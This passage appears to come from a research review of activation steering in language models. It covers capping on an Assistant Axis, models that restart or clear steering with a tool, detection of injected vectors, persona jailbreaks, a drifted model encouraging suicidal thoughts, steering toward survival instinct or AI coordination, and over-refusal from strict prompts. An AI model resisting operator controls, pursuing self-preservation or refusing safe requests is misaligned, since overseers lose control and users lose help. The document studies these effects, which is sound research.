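Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, found neither fading nor breakdown. Reasoning models often stop to check their working, and the paper uses a steering vector to discourage these checks. In one test with Qwen3-1.7B, Vitenko added the vector at every paragraph break in the working and counted the paragraphs that began with an expression of doubt, such as "Wait" or "Hmm". The vector removed 99% to 100% of these expressions, from the first paragraph to the fiftieth.

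The effect of adding the vector did not accumulate across tokens. Vitenko ran 789 steered answers through the model again, with and without the vector, to see how much the earlier additions affected later tokens. For 99.1% of those tokens, the probability changed by less than 20%.

Vitenko's vector altered one token per paragraph, while CAA altered every token, which is probably the main difference from the 20-turn comparison. Vitenko also looked only at single answers to maths problems, so the result is weak evidence about a conversation in which a user keeps changing the subject. The count of paragraphs expressing doubt relies on certain English words, but the steered model sometimes checked its work without using any of them, and on hard problems it switched to Chinese in 37% of answers. The real reduction in checking was therefore smaller than the count suggests.

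In both experiments, the operator steered throughout. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, tested what effect remains after the vector is removed. They used function vectors, which come from the outputs of selected attention heads and represent a task, such as translating English words into Spanish. While the model was computing a single answer, they added a vector at an early layer and subtracted it at a later one.

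The effect of the early push disappeared when the subtraction came soon afterwards. It survived only when the subtraction came late in the network, at depths where other vectors of the same size had also begun to affect the answer. If the push had set the model to translating, the effect should have survived the early subtraction too. Shih and colleagues found no sign that the push turned into a state the model could maintain by itself.

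An edit to the activations can last under other conditions. In the same paper, the researchers trained models to solve puzzles by writing down the current position after every move. They then changed the activations behind one written position but left the text alone. Depending on the puzzle, the model applied the next move to the altered position in 80% or 91% of cases. In one puzzle, it still followed the altered version about 86% of the time at each of the next three steps. These models had learned to use that part of their activations as a record of the position, but an ordinary steering vector does not appear to add anything the model uses as a record.

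So the experiments are consistent with each other if a vector works only while the operator keeps adding it. Automatic enrolment had a similar limit in Britain, where workers who moved to an employer without it did not keep up the habit of saving.

This reading goes a little beyond the evidence, because Shih and colleagues removed their vectors while the model was computing a single answer, and they did not use CAA. If the vector were switched off at turn 10 of a conversation, ten steered replies would remain in the context, and the model might go on imitating them, just as Llama 2 adopted its partner's instructions in Li and colleagues' experiment. A researcher could test this by running two copies of a conversation, switching off the vector halfway through both, and replacing the steered replies with ordinary ones in the second. If the behaviour continued only in the first copy, the steered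 replies were sustaining it.

### What extra strength costs

Multiplying a weak steering vector by a larger number often strengthens the behaviour only up to a point. Bas and Novak tried strengths from 1 to 20. For most behaviours, the behaviour score peaked at a low or moderate strength and then fell, while coherence and relevance fell throughout. *DIAL* (2026) also warns that more strength does not reliably bring more of the behaviour, and proposes a small trained component that calculates the size of the change separately for each token.

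An experiment by Shih and colleagues may help explain why strong vectors do damage. They gave a model several worked examples of a task, then the same examples with the answers shuffled, and measured how much the activations differed. That difference is the natural size of the change the vector is supposed to imitate. Vectors of that size had almost no effect. The vectors that worked were 77 times that size in a Qwen model and 26 times in a Llama model.

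For comparison, the researchers copied the activations from the correct examples into every remaining layer. The full-sized vectors had 54% of the effect of this copying in Qwen and 82% in Llama. In Qwen, three other directions of the same length, including one made for a different task, worked at least as well as the right vector, so part of that vector's success had little to do with its meaning. In Llama, only the right vector worked. The researchers tested one task and one layer per model, both chosen because steering worked there, and did not measure the quality of longer text.

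Steering can lower accuracy without any visible sign in the text. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Vitenko's vector shortened the output of Qwen3-1.7B by 45.8% and lowered accuracy by only 0.8 percentage points. On a harder set with five levels of difficulty, accuracy did not change at the easiest level but fell by 8.2 points at the hardest. On competition problems, accuracy fell by between 3.2 and 7.0 points in four models of different sizes.

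This is probably because the vector suppresses useful checks along with pointless ones. Vitenko trained a classifier to predict from the activations when a useful check was coming, and skipped the steering at those points. This preserved no more accuracy than skipping it at the same number of random points. The 5% pension default similarly seems to have led some people to save less than they otherwise would have. An instruction to solve problems concisely shortened the GSM8K output by 34.9% with no clear loss of accuracy, so the vector had little advantage over a plain request on those problems.

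Steering too strongly also caused loops here. When the added vector was twice as long as the activations, the largest model (235 billion parameters) kept generating text until it hit the length limit in 39% of its answers.

### A floor instead of a push

An operator can avoid some of these drawbacks by intervening only when the activations leave their usual range. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Assistant Axis* for the helpful-assistant persona that companies train into their chatbots.

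They first had to find a direction that represents the persona. They gave three models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B) system prompts for 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. Each role had five prompts and 240 questions, which makes 1,200 replies. An AI judge picked out the replies in which the model fully played the role, and the researchers averaged the activations for each role. They also averaged the activations when the model answered the same questions as itself. The Assistant Axis is

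(average h as the default assistant) − (average h over the fully played roles).

This is much the same subtraction as in CAA, with the default persona as the target behaviour. The axis was also close to the main line along which the roles differed. The default assistant sat almost at one end of that line, near roles such as reviewer and consultant, while the bard and ghost roles sat towards the other end.

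A reply's position along the axis shows how far the model has moved from its default. Lu and colleagues tracked this position through conversations and found that coding and practical questions kept the models near the assistant end, while conversations with emotionally vulnerable users or about the model's own inner workings moved them away. Ding and colleagues, however, found that long coding sessions made most of the models they tested act less like assistants, though Llama 3.3 70B, which appears in both studies, was an exception.

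The remedy is activation capping. Despite the name, it sets a floor. Let p be the position of the current activations along the axis, u the axis scaled to length 1, and τ the floor. Then

if p is below τ, h becomes h + (τ − p)·u; otherwise h stays as it is.

Suppose an ordinary question puts the model at 5. A floor of 4 would leave it there, while an ordinary steering vector that always adds 3 would move it to 8.

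| Conversation | Position before | After adding 3 | With a floor of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| Emotional conversation | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Determined attempt to change the persona | −2 | 1 | 4 |

The constant vector pushes the ordinary question far beyond its usual position, though it needed no correction, and is still too weak in the last row. The floor doesn't change the ordinary question and works in both of the other cases.

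Lu and colleagues report that capping reduced harmful and bizarre replies without lowering the models' capabilities. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, the uncapped Llama model drifted from the assistant persona and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts, which capping helped prevent. Capping also made the models more resistant to prompts that assign them another character to get harmful answers.

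Herbster and colleagues found a similar advantage for selective steering. Besides the constant vector, they tested two methods that act only on tokens below a threshold. One moves them to a fixed target, and the other reflects them across the threshold, so tokens further below it move further. Both maintained honesty and compassion about as well as the constant vector, with less repetition. The reflecting method harmed the models' general abilities least.

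A cap is closer to a hard constraint than a plain vector is. Whatever the user writes, it keeps the model's position on the Assistant Axis from falling below a set floor at the layers where the operator applies it, and it changes nothing when the position is already above the floor. But this does not reliably prevent harm, because the position measures how much the model resembles its usual self, and a model can give dangerous advice in the manner of a consultant.

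The floor also leaves most of the model's activity free, because it limits only one direction. All the main directions in which the roles differed together accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations during ordinary chats. Steering a model towards the assistant end makes harmful answers less common but does not rule them out. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) steered Qwen3-32B that way while prompting it to play a harmful character. It still gave clear help with 22.9% of the harmful requests, down from 51.1% without steering.

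A floor can also be set in the wrong place. Lu and colleagues set theirs at the 25th percentile of the positions in an English calibration sample, because that gave the best balance between safety and capability. When Yoo and colleagues measured the default persona of Qwen3-32B in 31 languages, it lay above the English floor only in English. In the other 30, the cap would alter the model's ordinary replies, most of all in languages with little text on the web. Yoo and colleagues compared average activations and did not run the capped model, so they cannot say how much harm this would do. Herbster and colleagues did find harm from a misplaced threshold. Their honesty threshold for Llama also triggered steering on neutral text, such as the questions in general-knowledge tests, and the method that moves tokens to a fixed target then lowered the model's scores.

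Yoo and colleagues suggest calibrating the floor separately for each language. Their results imply that the direction may also need to be language-specific. The assistant axis they extracted in Spanish had a cosine similarity of 0.91 with the English one, but the Swahili axis had a similarity of only 0.38.

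## A model that recovers while it is being steered

A steering vector can also lose its effect partway through a reply, while the operator is still adding it at full strength. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) describe replies in which a steered Llama 3.3 70B strays from the question, writes something like "wait, that's not right", and goes back to answering. They call this resistance endogenous because it arises within the model, without anyone asking for it.

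### Body positions in a probability lesson

McKenzie and colleagues asked the model 38 everyday questions, such as how to add two fractions or fold a fitted sheet. For each reply, they chose an unrelated concept and steered the model towards it on every token. The steering directions came from a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that breaks activations down into a large number of features, many of which match a recognisable concept. The researchers excluded features already active in normal answers to the question. They also excluded abstract features, because it is harder to tell when a reply has strayed towards them.

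The researchers set the steering strength separately for each feature, aiming for an average score of 30 out of 100 on the model's first attempt. Unsteered answers averaged about 91. An AI judge split each reply into attempts wherever the model explicitly started over, then scored each attempt. The researchers counted a recovery as successful if the last attempt scored higher than the first by any amount.

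McKenzie and colleagues give an example in which Llama was asked how to calculate probability while a vector steered it towards body positions. Llama first advised standing with feet together, leaning forward and counting each "zap" in the body. After a similar passage about sitting, it wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!", apologised and explained probability in the ordinary way. The first attempt scored 0 and the second 75. The second included a stray reference to Snell's law, which describes how light bends, so the vector was probably still affecting the text.

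Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered replies. About half of the restarts led to a better answer, so the model recovered in 3.8% of its steered replies. The other four models, Llama 3.1 8B and three from the Gemma 2 family, restarted in at most 1.2% of replies and recovered in fewer than 1%. Without steering, there were no restarts in 7,892 replies. Vectors made from Wikipedia articles gave a similar recovery rate of 3.6%, though from only 278 replies.

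The gap between the models may not be due to size, since they differ in design and training too. The researchers also chose the largest model's steering layer partly because recoveries were clearer there.

Recoveries were most common slightly below the calibrated strength. Weak steering leaves the model little to correct, while very strong steering reduces its text to repetition. The exact peak is uncertain because this test had only about 226 replies at each strength, so the highest recovery rate, 1.0%, amounts to about two replies.

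### What sets off a restart

The model might restart because it detects something wrong in its activations, or because it reads its own text and recognizes that it is off topic. To separate these explanations, McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered copy of Llama the first 500 to 2,000 characters of steered, off-topic replies as the start of its own answer, then let it continue.

The unsteered copy restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, depending on the length of the passage, while the steered model restarted in only 2% to 3% of replies to the same questions. The steered rate is lower than the overall 7.4% because the test needed long off-topic passages, which excluded questions where the model had restarted early. Off-topic text alone can therefore cause a restart, and steering seems to make one less likely. About 95% of the unsteered copy's restarts improved the answer, compared with about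 50% under steering.

In *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, Cetoli (2026) found similar reactions without changing any activations. While 19 open models answered simple factual questions, a program replaced every "the" they wrote with an unrelated word. When asked for the capital of Australia, Gemma 4 31B wrote "Canoeberra is canoeberra. Wait, I mean Canberra."

The models remarked on the odd word in 1% to 46% of replies, but said that a word had been substituted in fewer than 0.1%. When they gave a cause, it was usually a typo, a joke or a mistake in the question. Llama's apology for its "mistake" in the probability lesson is likewise not evidence that it had detected a vector.

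### Staying on topic afterwards

Once the model has restarted, its first few on-topic sentences might be enough to keep the rest of the answer on topic. McKenzie and colleagues tested this with 447 recoveries, scoring steered text in three situations with a simpler relevance measure than the main experiment used.

| What came before the scored text | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.7 |
| Ordinary on-topic text, as long as the recovered part of the reply | 30.4 |
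| The model's own off-topic passage and restart | 54.5 |

On-topic text raised the score by about 22 points, slightly less than half of the 46-point gain after a natural restart. McKenzie and colleagues offer several possible explanations for the difference. An explicit correction may be a stronger cue than ordinary on-topic text, restarting may engage other processes inside the model, or the model might use the disturbance as information about what to suppress.

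Part of the gap may also come from how the researchers chose the replies. By the paper's definition, a reply counts as a recovery only if the last attempt improved, so the last row seems to contain only successes, while the other rows include whatever the model wrote.

The researchers also used a repetition penalty, which makes a model less likely to reuse words. After a restart, the penalty would discourage words from the off-topic passage, but after on-topic text it would discourage words the answer needs. A fairer test would cut each reply right after the restart phrase, have the steered model continue it several times, and count every continuation.

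### Removing features and adding an instruction

McKenzie and colleagues then tried to reduce restarts by removing features and to increase them by adding an instruction. The table shows the results for Llama 3.3 70B under steering.

| Change | Restarted | Recovered | Share of restarts that improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4% | 3.8% | 51% |
| 26 selected features removed | 5.5% | 2.8% | 51% |
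| 26 random features removed | 7.9% | 4.2% | 53% |
| Instruction to get back on track | 31.7% | 14.8% | 47% |

The researchers found the 26 features by looking for ones whose activity differed between correct question-answer pairs and shuffled pairs. Setting these features to zero reduced restarts by a quarter, while removing random features with similar activity did not. The 26 features therefore contribute to restarts, but most restarts happened without them.

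The features are not simply detectors of off-topic text, since about half were no more active on such text. The evidence from new questions is also thin. The paper reports that recoveries fell by 30% to 45% on 20 questions not used to find the features. However, its figures for removing all 26 work out to a fall of only about 24%, from roughly 12 recoveries to nine, which could easily be chance.

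The researchers set a prompt directly against a steering vector by adding a sentence to the question that told the model to "stop and force yourself to get back on track" if it noticed itself going off topic. Restarts became more than four times as common, and successful recoveries increased by nearly the same factor. But first attempts scored about the same as before, so the instruction mainly made the model more likely to start again after straying and did not prevent it from straying in the first place.

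The share of restarts that improved the answer did not rise, and about 17% of all replies now contained a restart that did not help. McKenzie and colleagues caution that the instruction may simply make restart phrases more likely. Training Llama 3.1 8B on examples of self-correction also led to more restarts but no higher success rate.

A developer who uses both methods could therefore weaken a steering vector by accident. For example, a system prompt that tells the model to check whether it is on topic might lead it to undo the steering.

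### How much resistance 3.8% represents

The recoveries show that a vector can be applied to every token without controlling the whole reply. But about 96% of replies contained no successful explicit recovery, so the model's resistance to steering is far from reliable.

But the vector may not have derailed all of those replies. First attempts tended to be either mostly on topic or completely derailed. If each had scored either 0 or 90, the actual average of 26 would mean that about 29% had stayed on topic throughout.

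A model can also return to the question without announcing it. McKenzie and colleagues tried to measure these silent recoveries with another AI judge, which they dropped because it gave high scores to replies in which a human rater saw little recovery. Even without steering, Llama explicitly restarted at most 13.5% of the time when given an off-topic opening, so a low restart rate under steering does not show that the vector suppressed most restarts.

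The steering was also unrelated to the task. A passage about body positions is an obvious mistake in a lesson on probability, but a vector for honesty or a formal tone would usually produce text that still answers the question. If the model restarts mainly because it notices off-topic text, these vectors should cause fewer restarts. McKenzie and colleagues warn that resistance to steering could interfere with safety measures as well as attacks, but they did not test steering used for either purpose. The restarts also don't look much like human reactance, since the model returns to what the user asked instead of defying a restriction.

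Llama 3.3 dates from December 2024, and there seems to be no direct replication on a newer model. The blog post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* describes a small related test on Gemma 3 models, which its author tried to steer into saying that a caracara, which is a falcon, is an owl. The larger models became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer, so they resisted the steering in a different way, without recovering. The author suspects that larger models recall facts more redundantly, but a better vector might have worked.

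### Detecting a vector and resisting it

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) added vectors for particular concepts to the activations of Claude models and asked the models whether they detected an injected thought. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time.

Lindsey counts a model's detection of steering as introspection only if the model could not have inferred the steering from its own earlier output. Some Claude replies meet this condition because they report the injection immediately, before the vector has visibly affected the text. Llama's restarts do not meet it, since off-topic text alone can produce them.

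Results for open models depend heavily on the test:

- In Llama 3.1 8B, *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that steering made "yes" more likely whatever the question, including whether humans can breathe underwater. A "yes" to the question about injected thoughts was therefore no sign of detection.
- *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found that Gemma 3 27B could detect injections without false alarms. Removing a direction associated with refusals raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms from zero to 7.3%.
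- A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters normally denied any injection. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, raised its sensitivity from 0.3% to 39.9% by first giving it a document arguing that AI introspection is possible.
- Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, added a direction associated with pain. Qwen2.5-32B did not name pain in any of 2,880 steered trials, although a simple classifier could distinguish pain from sadness in its activations almost perfectly.

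Activations can thus contain clear evidence of steering that the model does not report unless the prompt or training brings it out.

Even a model that reports steering reliably may not resist it. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven models to detect injected concepts, and the best detected 95.5% of concepts it had not been trained on. They then steered five of the models towards wrong answers to factual questions, and all five gave the intended answer more often than they had before the training. The rate rose from 14.1% to 39.6% for Gemma 2 9B and from 24.2% to 28.6% for Qwen 2.5 7B.

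Part of the reason is that strong steering often made the original models incoherent, while the trained ones stayed fluent but gave the wrong answer. The training also weakened some of their other abilities.

### A tool for switching steering off

In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) told OLMo-2-32B that an "adjustment" might affect its replies, without saying what the adjustment did, and gave it a tool to clear the adjustment from its next reply.

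| Vector | Turns on which the model cleared it |
|---|---|
| Negative feelings, full strength | About 35% |
| Negative feelings, half strength | About 21% |
| Random direction | About 7% |
| Positive feelings | 4–5% |

The model was much more likely to remove the negative vector than a random one, but still left the negative one in place on about two-thirds of turns. In one conversation, it removed the vector while writing that it had no personal experiences, so its actions did not match its description of itself.

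The model may have been reacting to the negative text it had just written, but text does not explain all the effects Berg and Kaiser found. In another experiment, a model wrote descriptions of two imaginary places without steering. The researchers then added a vector only while the model reprocessed the description of one place, and switched it off before asking the model to choose between the two. In five of seven models, positive steering made that place more attractive and negative steering made it less so, even though the descriptions had not changed.

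A vector can therefore influence a later choice through the stored results for earlier tokens, even after the operator stops adding it. Shih and colleagues' single-answer test did not settle whether this happens.

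## Two formal models of what a prompt or a vector changes

A vector that raises the rate of a behaviour from 50% to 88% in one experiment may raise it only from 2% to 12% in another, even if it pushes equally hard in both, so it is difficult to compare interventions by percentages alone. Two recent papers use equations to separate how hard an intervention pushes from the conditions around it. One models steering vectors and examples as changes in a model's beliefs, and the other uses signal detection theory to study how system prompts affect refusals.

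### Starting belief and evidence

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, treat a persona as a hypothesis about how the assistant behaves. The language model starts with some degree of belief in the hypothesis, and the context adds evidence. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, multiplies the starting odds by the strength of the evidence. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

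log odds of the persona = starting log odds + evidence from the context.

Log odds of zero correspond to a probability of 50%.

In Bigelow and colleagues' experiments, the evidence is a set of examples, earlier exchanges where the assistant answers as the persona would. If every example counted equally, the evidence would grow in proportion to N, the number of examples. Earlier research found that later examples add less than early ones, so their model uses N^(1−α) instead, where α is between 0 and 1.

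For steering, they assume that the log odds are a weighted sum of the activations at some layer. Adding a vector then shifts the log odds by the same amount whatever the text says, as in the formal-tone example in the opening section. Because this shift does not depend on the evidence, they interpret it as a change in the starting belief.

The full equation is

log odds = a·m + b + γ·N^(1−α).

Here m is the steering strength, a is the effect of each unit of strength, b is the starting log odds without steering, and γ is the weight of the examples. The persona becomes more likely than not when the log odds pass zero, which happens at

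N* = [−(a·m + b) / γ]^(1/(1−α)).

### An invented example with a music hater

Suppose a chatbot normally says it likes music, and a user fills the context with exchanges in which the assistant finds music boring. With invented values of a = 1, b = −4, γ = 0.5 and α = 0.5, the equation becomes

log odds = −4 + m + 0.5√N.

The table shows the probability that the chatbot's next answer fits the music-hating persona. A negative m steers against the persona.

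| Examples in the context | m = −2 | m = 0 | m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 1.8% | 12% |
| 16 | 1.8% | 12% | 50% |
| 64 | 12% | 50% | 88% |
| 144 | 50% | 88% | 98% |

Without steering, the behaviour tips at 64 examples. Steering towards the persona lowers the tipping point to 16, and steering against it raises the tipping point to 144. The vector moves the tipping point but does not remove it, because enough examples can always outweigh a fixed amount of steering.

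The user may need many examples, because later ones add less. The first adds 0.5 to the log odds, but the hundredth adds only about 0.025. At m = −6, the behaviour would tip at 400 examples, so a user whose context had room for only 300 could never reach that point. The vector would then be a hard constraint in practice, at least against this kind of pressure.

In the table, raising m from 0 to 2 always adds 2 to the log odds, but it increases the probability by about 10 percentage points with no examples and by about 38 with 64 examples. A researcher who looked only at percentages might wrongly conclude that the context had made the vector stronger.

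### Tests on five personas

Bigelow and colleagues tested the equation on five personas: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. Each persona had 1,000 questions asking whether a statement was something the model would say. The answer that fit the persona was "yes" for half of the questions and "no" for the rest, so a model could not score well by always answering "yes".

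The main experiments used Llama 3.1 8B, with up to 128 examples in the context and a steering vector made by CAA. For each number of examples, the researchers drew 100 random sequences and averaged the probability of the answer that matched the persona. They then fitted a, b, γ and α separately for each persona, using 725 averages, one for each combination of 29 steering strengths and 25 numbers of examples.

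To test the fit, they left out about three neighbouring strengths at a time and predicted the results for them. The average correlation between the predicted and actual probabilities was 0.98 for Llama and Qwen 2.5 7B, and 0.97 for Gemma 2 9B. For the tipping points alone, the correlation was 0.97 for Llama and Gemma, and 0.91 for Qwen.

The equation also worked outside these main tests. The correlation was 0.98 on Llama 3.1 70B, which adopted the personas after only a few examples, and 0.96 on a task where the model had to learn swapped labels for financial news. It was lower, at 0.87, for traits that models already tend to show, such as an interest in science.

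These correlations are impressive for an equation with four adjustable numbers, but the test was fairly easy. Many of the averages were close to 0% or 100%, so any curve that rises at about the right place would more easily achieve a high correlation. The fit also included data from neighbouring strengths for every number of examples, so the predictions were mostly interpolations. They did not show whether the equation holds for contexts longer than those in the fit.

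### Where the equation stops working

Steering followed the equation only at moderate strengths, which for Llama meant −3 to 3 for psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism, and −1.5 to 1.5 for the other two personas. At much larger strengths, the answers moved towards 50%, even with many examples. A developer therefore can't keep moving the tipping point further by strengthening the vector. In some models, such as Microsoft's phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect at any strength.

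The equation describes averages and may fit individual conversations poorly. The experiments also used only examples that supported the persona, while a normal conversation includes some replies that fit a persona and some that don't. The theory could cover this mix, since an answer that contradicts the persona should count as evidence against it, but the experiments did not test it. McKenzie and colleagues report a result that loosely fits the idea, in which a steered Llama stayed closer to the question when its context already contained on-topic text.

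If the equation is right, a fixed steering vector is a default whose strength the developer can adjust within limits. This would be refuted if, under a moderate vector, adding more examples eventually stopped raising the log odds while they were still below zero. The vector would then be blocking the persona, whereas the equation only allows it to delay the persona. Activation capping, which sets a floor on the model's position along the assistant direction, might produce such a ceiling on the log odds, because its correction grows as the activations move further below that floor. Bigelow and colleagues tested only vectors of fixed strength.

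### Steering with and against a system prompt

The equation was fitted to examples, but developers mostly use instructions. A natural extension is to let a system prompt add its own amount, s, to the log odds:

log odds = a·m + b + s.

The vector's contribution, a·m, should then be the same whether the prompt supports the behaviour, opposes it or is absent. Bigelow and colleagues did not test this, but two papers that propose new steering methods contain relevant results for ordinary vectors.

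Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models*, tested Gemma 2 9B on six behaviours, with 50 multiple-choice questions for each. Their prompts against these behaviours were short. To oppose a preference for immediate reward, for example, they told the model it was farsighted and thought a lot about the long term. The table shows the average probability of the answer that fitted the behaviour, before and after steering towards that behaviour with CAA.

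| Behaviour | Opposing prompt | No prompt | Supporting prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting correction | under 1% → 28% | 44% → 79% | 72% → 88% |
| Preferring immediate reward | 1% → 73% | 24% → 82% | 99% → 99% |
| Survival instinct | 44% → 66% | 67% → 79% | 91% → 90% |
| Coordinating with other AIs | 9% → 31% | 6% → 28% | 8% → 30% |
| Sycophancy | 53% → 70% | 53% → 72% | 56% → 70% |
| Hallucination | 24% → 27% | 29% → 30% | 20% → 37% |

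The vector clearly had an effect even when the prompt opposed it, but that effect doesn't look additive. Only the first three rows are a useful test, because the prompts hardly changed the other behaviours or changed them in an unexpected direction. In those three rows, the vector raised the log odds most when the prompt opposed it and least when the prompt supported it.

The discrepancy is large for accepting correction. Without a prompt, steering raised the log odds of this behavior by about 1.6. *Kernelized Activation Steering* (Abdullaev, Pham and colleagues, 2026) gives a more precise starting probability of 0.05% for the same model with the opposing prompt. Adding 1.6 to the log odds would raise that to only about 0.2%, but steering raised it to 28%, an increase in the log odds of about 6.7.

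Pham and colleagues tried two positive strengths, 1 and 2, and reported the better result. The better strength may have differed between prompts, but under the equation, doubling the strength only doubles its contribution, which is not enough to explain a fourfold difference.

Abdullaev and colleagues' results show a similar gap when the layer and strength are held fixed. In a test limited to two layers, steering raised the probability of accepting correction from 0.05% to 34% with the opposing prompt, but only from 43.5% to 47% with no prompt. For coordination with other AIs, the vector added between 1.9 and 2.0 to the log odds under all three prompts, as the equation predicts. But the starting probabilities were all between 6% and 9%, so this was a weak test of the equation.

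One explanation is that strong steering overrides both the prompt and the question. Where steering had a clear effect in the two-layer test, the probabilities ended between 33% and 60%, close to random guessing between two answers. This resembles the breakdown Bigelow and colleagues saw at large strengths. But this explanation can't be complete, because Pham and colleagues' vectors pushed some behaviours well above 70%.

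Averaging over questions could also make a vector look much stronger against an opposing prompt, even if its effect on each question is the same. Suppose that without a prompt, one question has log odds of 6 and another has −6, so the average probability is 50%. A vector that adds 6 to both raises the average to 75%, an increase of only 1.1 in the log odds of the average. If an opposing prompt puts both questions at −6, the same vector raises the average from 0.2% to 50%, an increase of 6.

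We therefore cannot tell from the published averages whether the effects of vectors and prompts add on individual questions. A better experiment would use one moderate steering strength, record the log odds for every question under all three prompts, and compare each question's log odds across the prompts. If the vector's contribution still changed with the prompt, the additive version of the equation would be wrong.

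A vector can override a system prompt that opposes it. When Abdullaev and colleagues searched all the layers of Gemma for the best setting, an ordinary vector raised the average probability of the six behaviours from 22% to 81% despite the opposing prompts. The same settings lowered the model's average score on five tests of general ability from 71.7 to 59.0. On Mistral 7B, the probability rose from 32% to 66% and the general ability score fell from 69.7 to 58.8. The researchers chose the settings only for their effect on the behaviours, so a weaker vector might have reduced general ability less.

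### Better judgement or more refusals

A system prompt that makes a model refuse more unsafe requests may have made it better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones, or may only have made it refuse more of everything. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) separates these possibilities with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study tasks such as recognising a face.

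We can picture the theory as assigning each request a suspicion score. The scores of safe requests form a bell curve, and the scores of unsafe requests form another with a higher average. The model refuses any request whose score is above a threshold. The distance between the curves represents how well the model's refusals distinguish safe requests from unsafe ones, and the threshold represents how willing it is to refuse.

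To calculate these quantities, let H be the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses and F the share of safe requests that it refuses. The function z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.9) = 1.28. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ · [z(H) + z(F)].

A higher d′ means better discrimination. A lower c means a lower threshold and therefore more refusals of both kinds.

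The threshold is much like the starting belief in Bigelow and colleagues' equation. If the two bell curves have the same width, the log odds that a request is unsafe rise linearly with its suspicion score. Lowering the threshold then has the same effect as adding a constant to the log odds of every request.

### An invented example of the cost of strictness

Suppose a model refuses 90% of unsafe requests and 10% of safe ones. Its d′ is 1.28 + 1.28 = 2.56, and its c is 0. If a stricter prompt changes only the threshold, d′ stays at 2.56 and both refusal rates rise.

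| Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused | c |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4% | 0.44 |
| 90% | 10% | 0 |
| 95% | 18% | −0.36 |
| 99% | 41% | −1.04 |

Raising correct refusals from 90% to 95% thus raises false refusals from 10% to about 18%. If 20 of every 1,000 requests are unsafe, the model with the stricter prompt refuses one more unsafe request and about 78 more safe ones. To reach 95% without more false refusals, the model would need to distinguish safe from unsafe requests better, with a d′ of about 2.93.

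### Seventy-two prompts and thirteen models

Gupta and Tanwisuth wrote 72 system prompts with eight aims, such as answering directly, refusing harmful requests, asking for clarification or offering safe alternatives. They wrote prompts for each aim at three levels of clarity, with three wordings per level. For refusals, a vague prompt might just tell the model to be "safety-first", an explicit one stated what to refuse, and the clearest also explained what to do in doubtful cases.

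They tested ten open models on 600 unsafe and 250 safe requests, changing the prompt but not the requests. They also tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but calculated each of these models' refusal rates from only 28 to 30 requests. An AI judge classified the replies.

The table gives each factor's partial η², the share of the variation that the factor accounts for after setting aside variation due to the other factors.

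| Factor | Discrimination (d′) | Willingness to refuse (c) |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of model | .914 | .942 |
| Aim of the prompt | .080 | .286 |
| Clarity of the prompt | .014 | .188 |

The choice of model had the largest effect on both discrimination (d′) and willingness to refuse (c, where a lower value means more willing). Prompts affected willingness to refuse much more than discrimination. All 13 models were more willing to refuse with the refusal prompts than with the prompts to answer directly, and the average c was 0.302 for the refusal prompts and 0.553 for the direct-answer prompts. At the average d′ of about 2.37, switching from the direct-answer prompts to the refusal prompts is equivalent to raising correct refusals from 74% to 81% and false refusals from 4% to 7%.

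Clearer prompts also made models refuse more, with c falling from 0.506 for vague prompts to 0.363 for the clearest. Their effect on d′ was small enough to be due to chance. This suggests some caution about the benefit McCauley and colleagues found from firmer wording in conflicts between developers and users. A test containing only conflicts can't show whether a model has become better at recognising forbidden requests or just stricter with everyone.

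The aim of the prompt had a small effect on discrimination. Average d′ was 2.46 for prompts to answer directly and 2.25 for prompts to answer only when the evidence was sufficient. However, most differences between the aims could be due to chance, and their direction varied from model to model.

### How firm these results are

The scores for the three frontier models are very uncertain. Only eight of the 28 requests that all 13 models shared were unsafe, so a different response to one of them would change a model's rate of correct refusals by 12.5 percentage points. Gemini's d′ of 4.08 was the highest in the study, but the ranking is unreliable with so few requests.

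The main finding, that the prompt's aim affects willingness to refuse more than discrimination, does not depend on those models. Among the ten open models, the partial η² for the prompt's aim was .360 for willingness to refuse and .063 for discrimination. When Gupta and Tanwisuth compared all 13 models on the same 28 requests, the figures were .215 and .060.

The definition of refusal is a more serious problem. The calculation counted only outright refusals, so a reply that declined an unsafe request and offered a safe alternative was treated as a failure to refuse. A prompt that encouraged such alternatives could therefore make a model look less willing to refuse without making it less safe. The AI judge was also poor at recognising these replies. It agreed with a human rater on 72 of 105 replies overall, but on only five of the 27 that the rater classed as safe help. So d′ measures how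 well refusals separate the two kinds of request, and it may understate how well the model can tell them apart.

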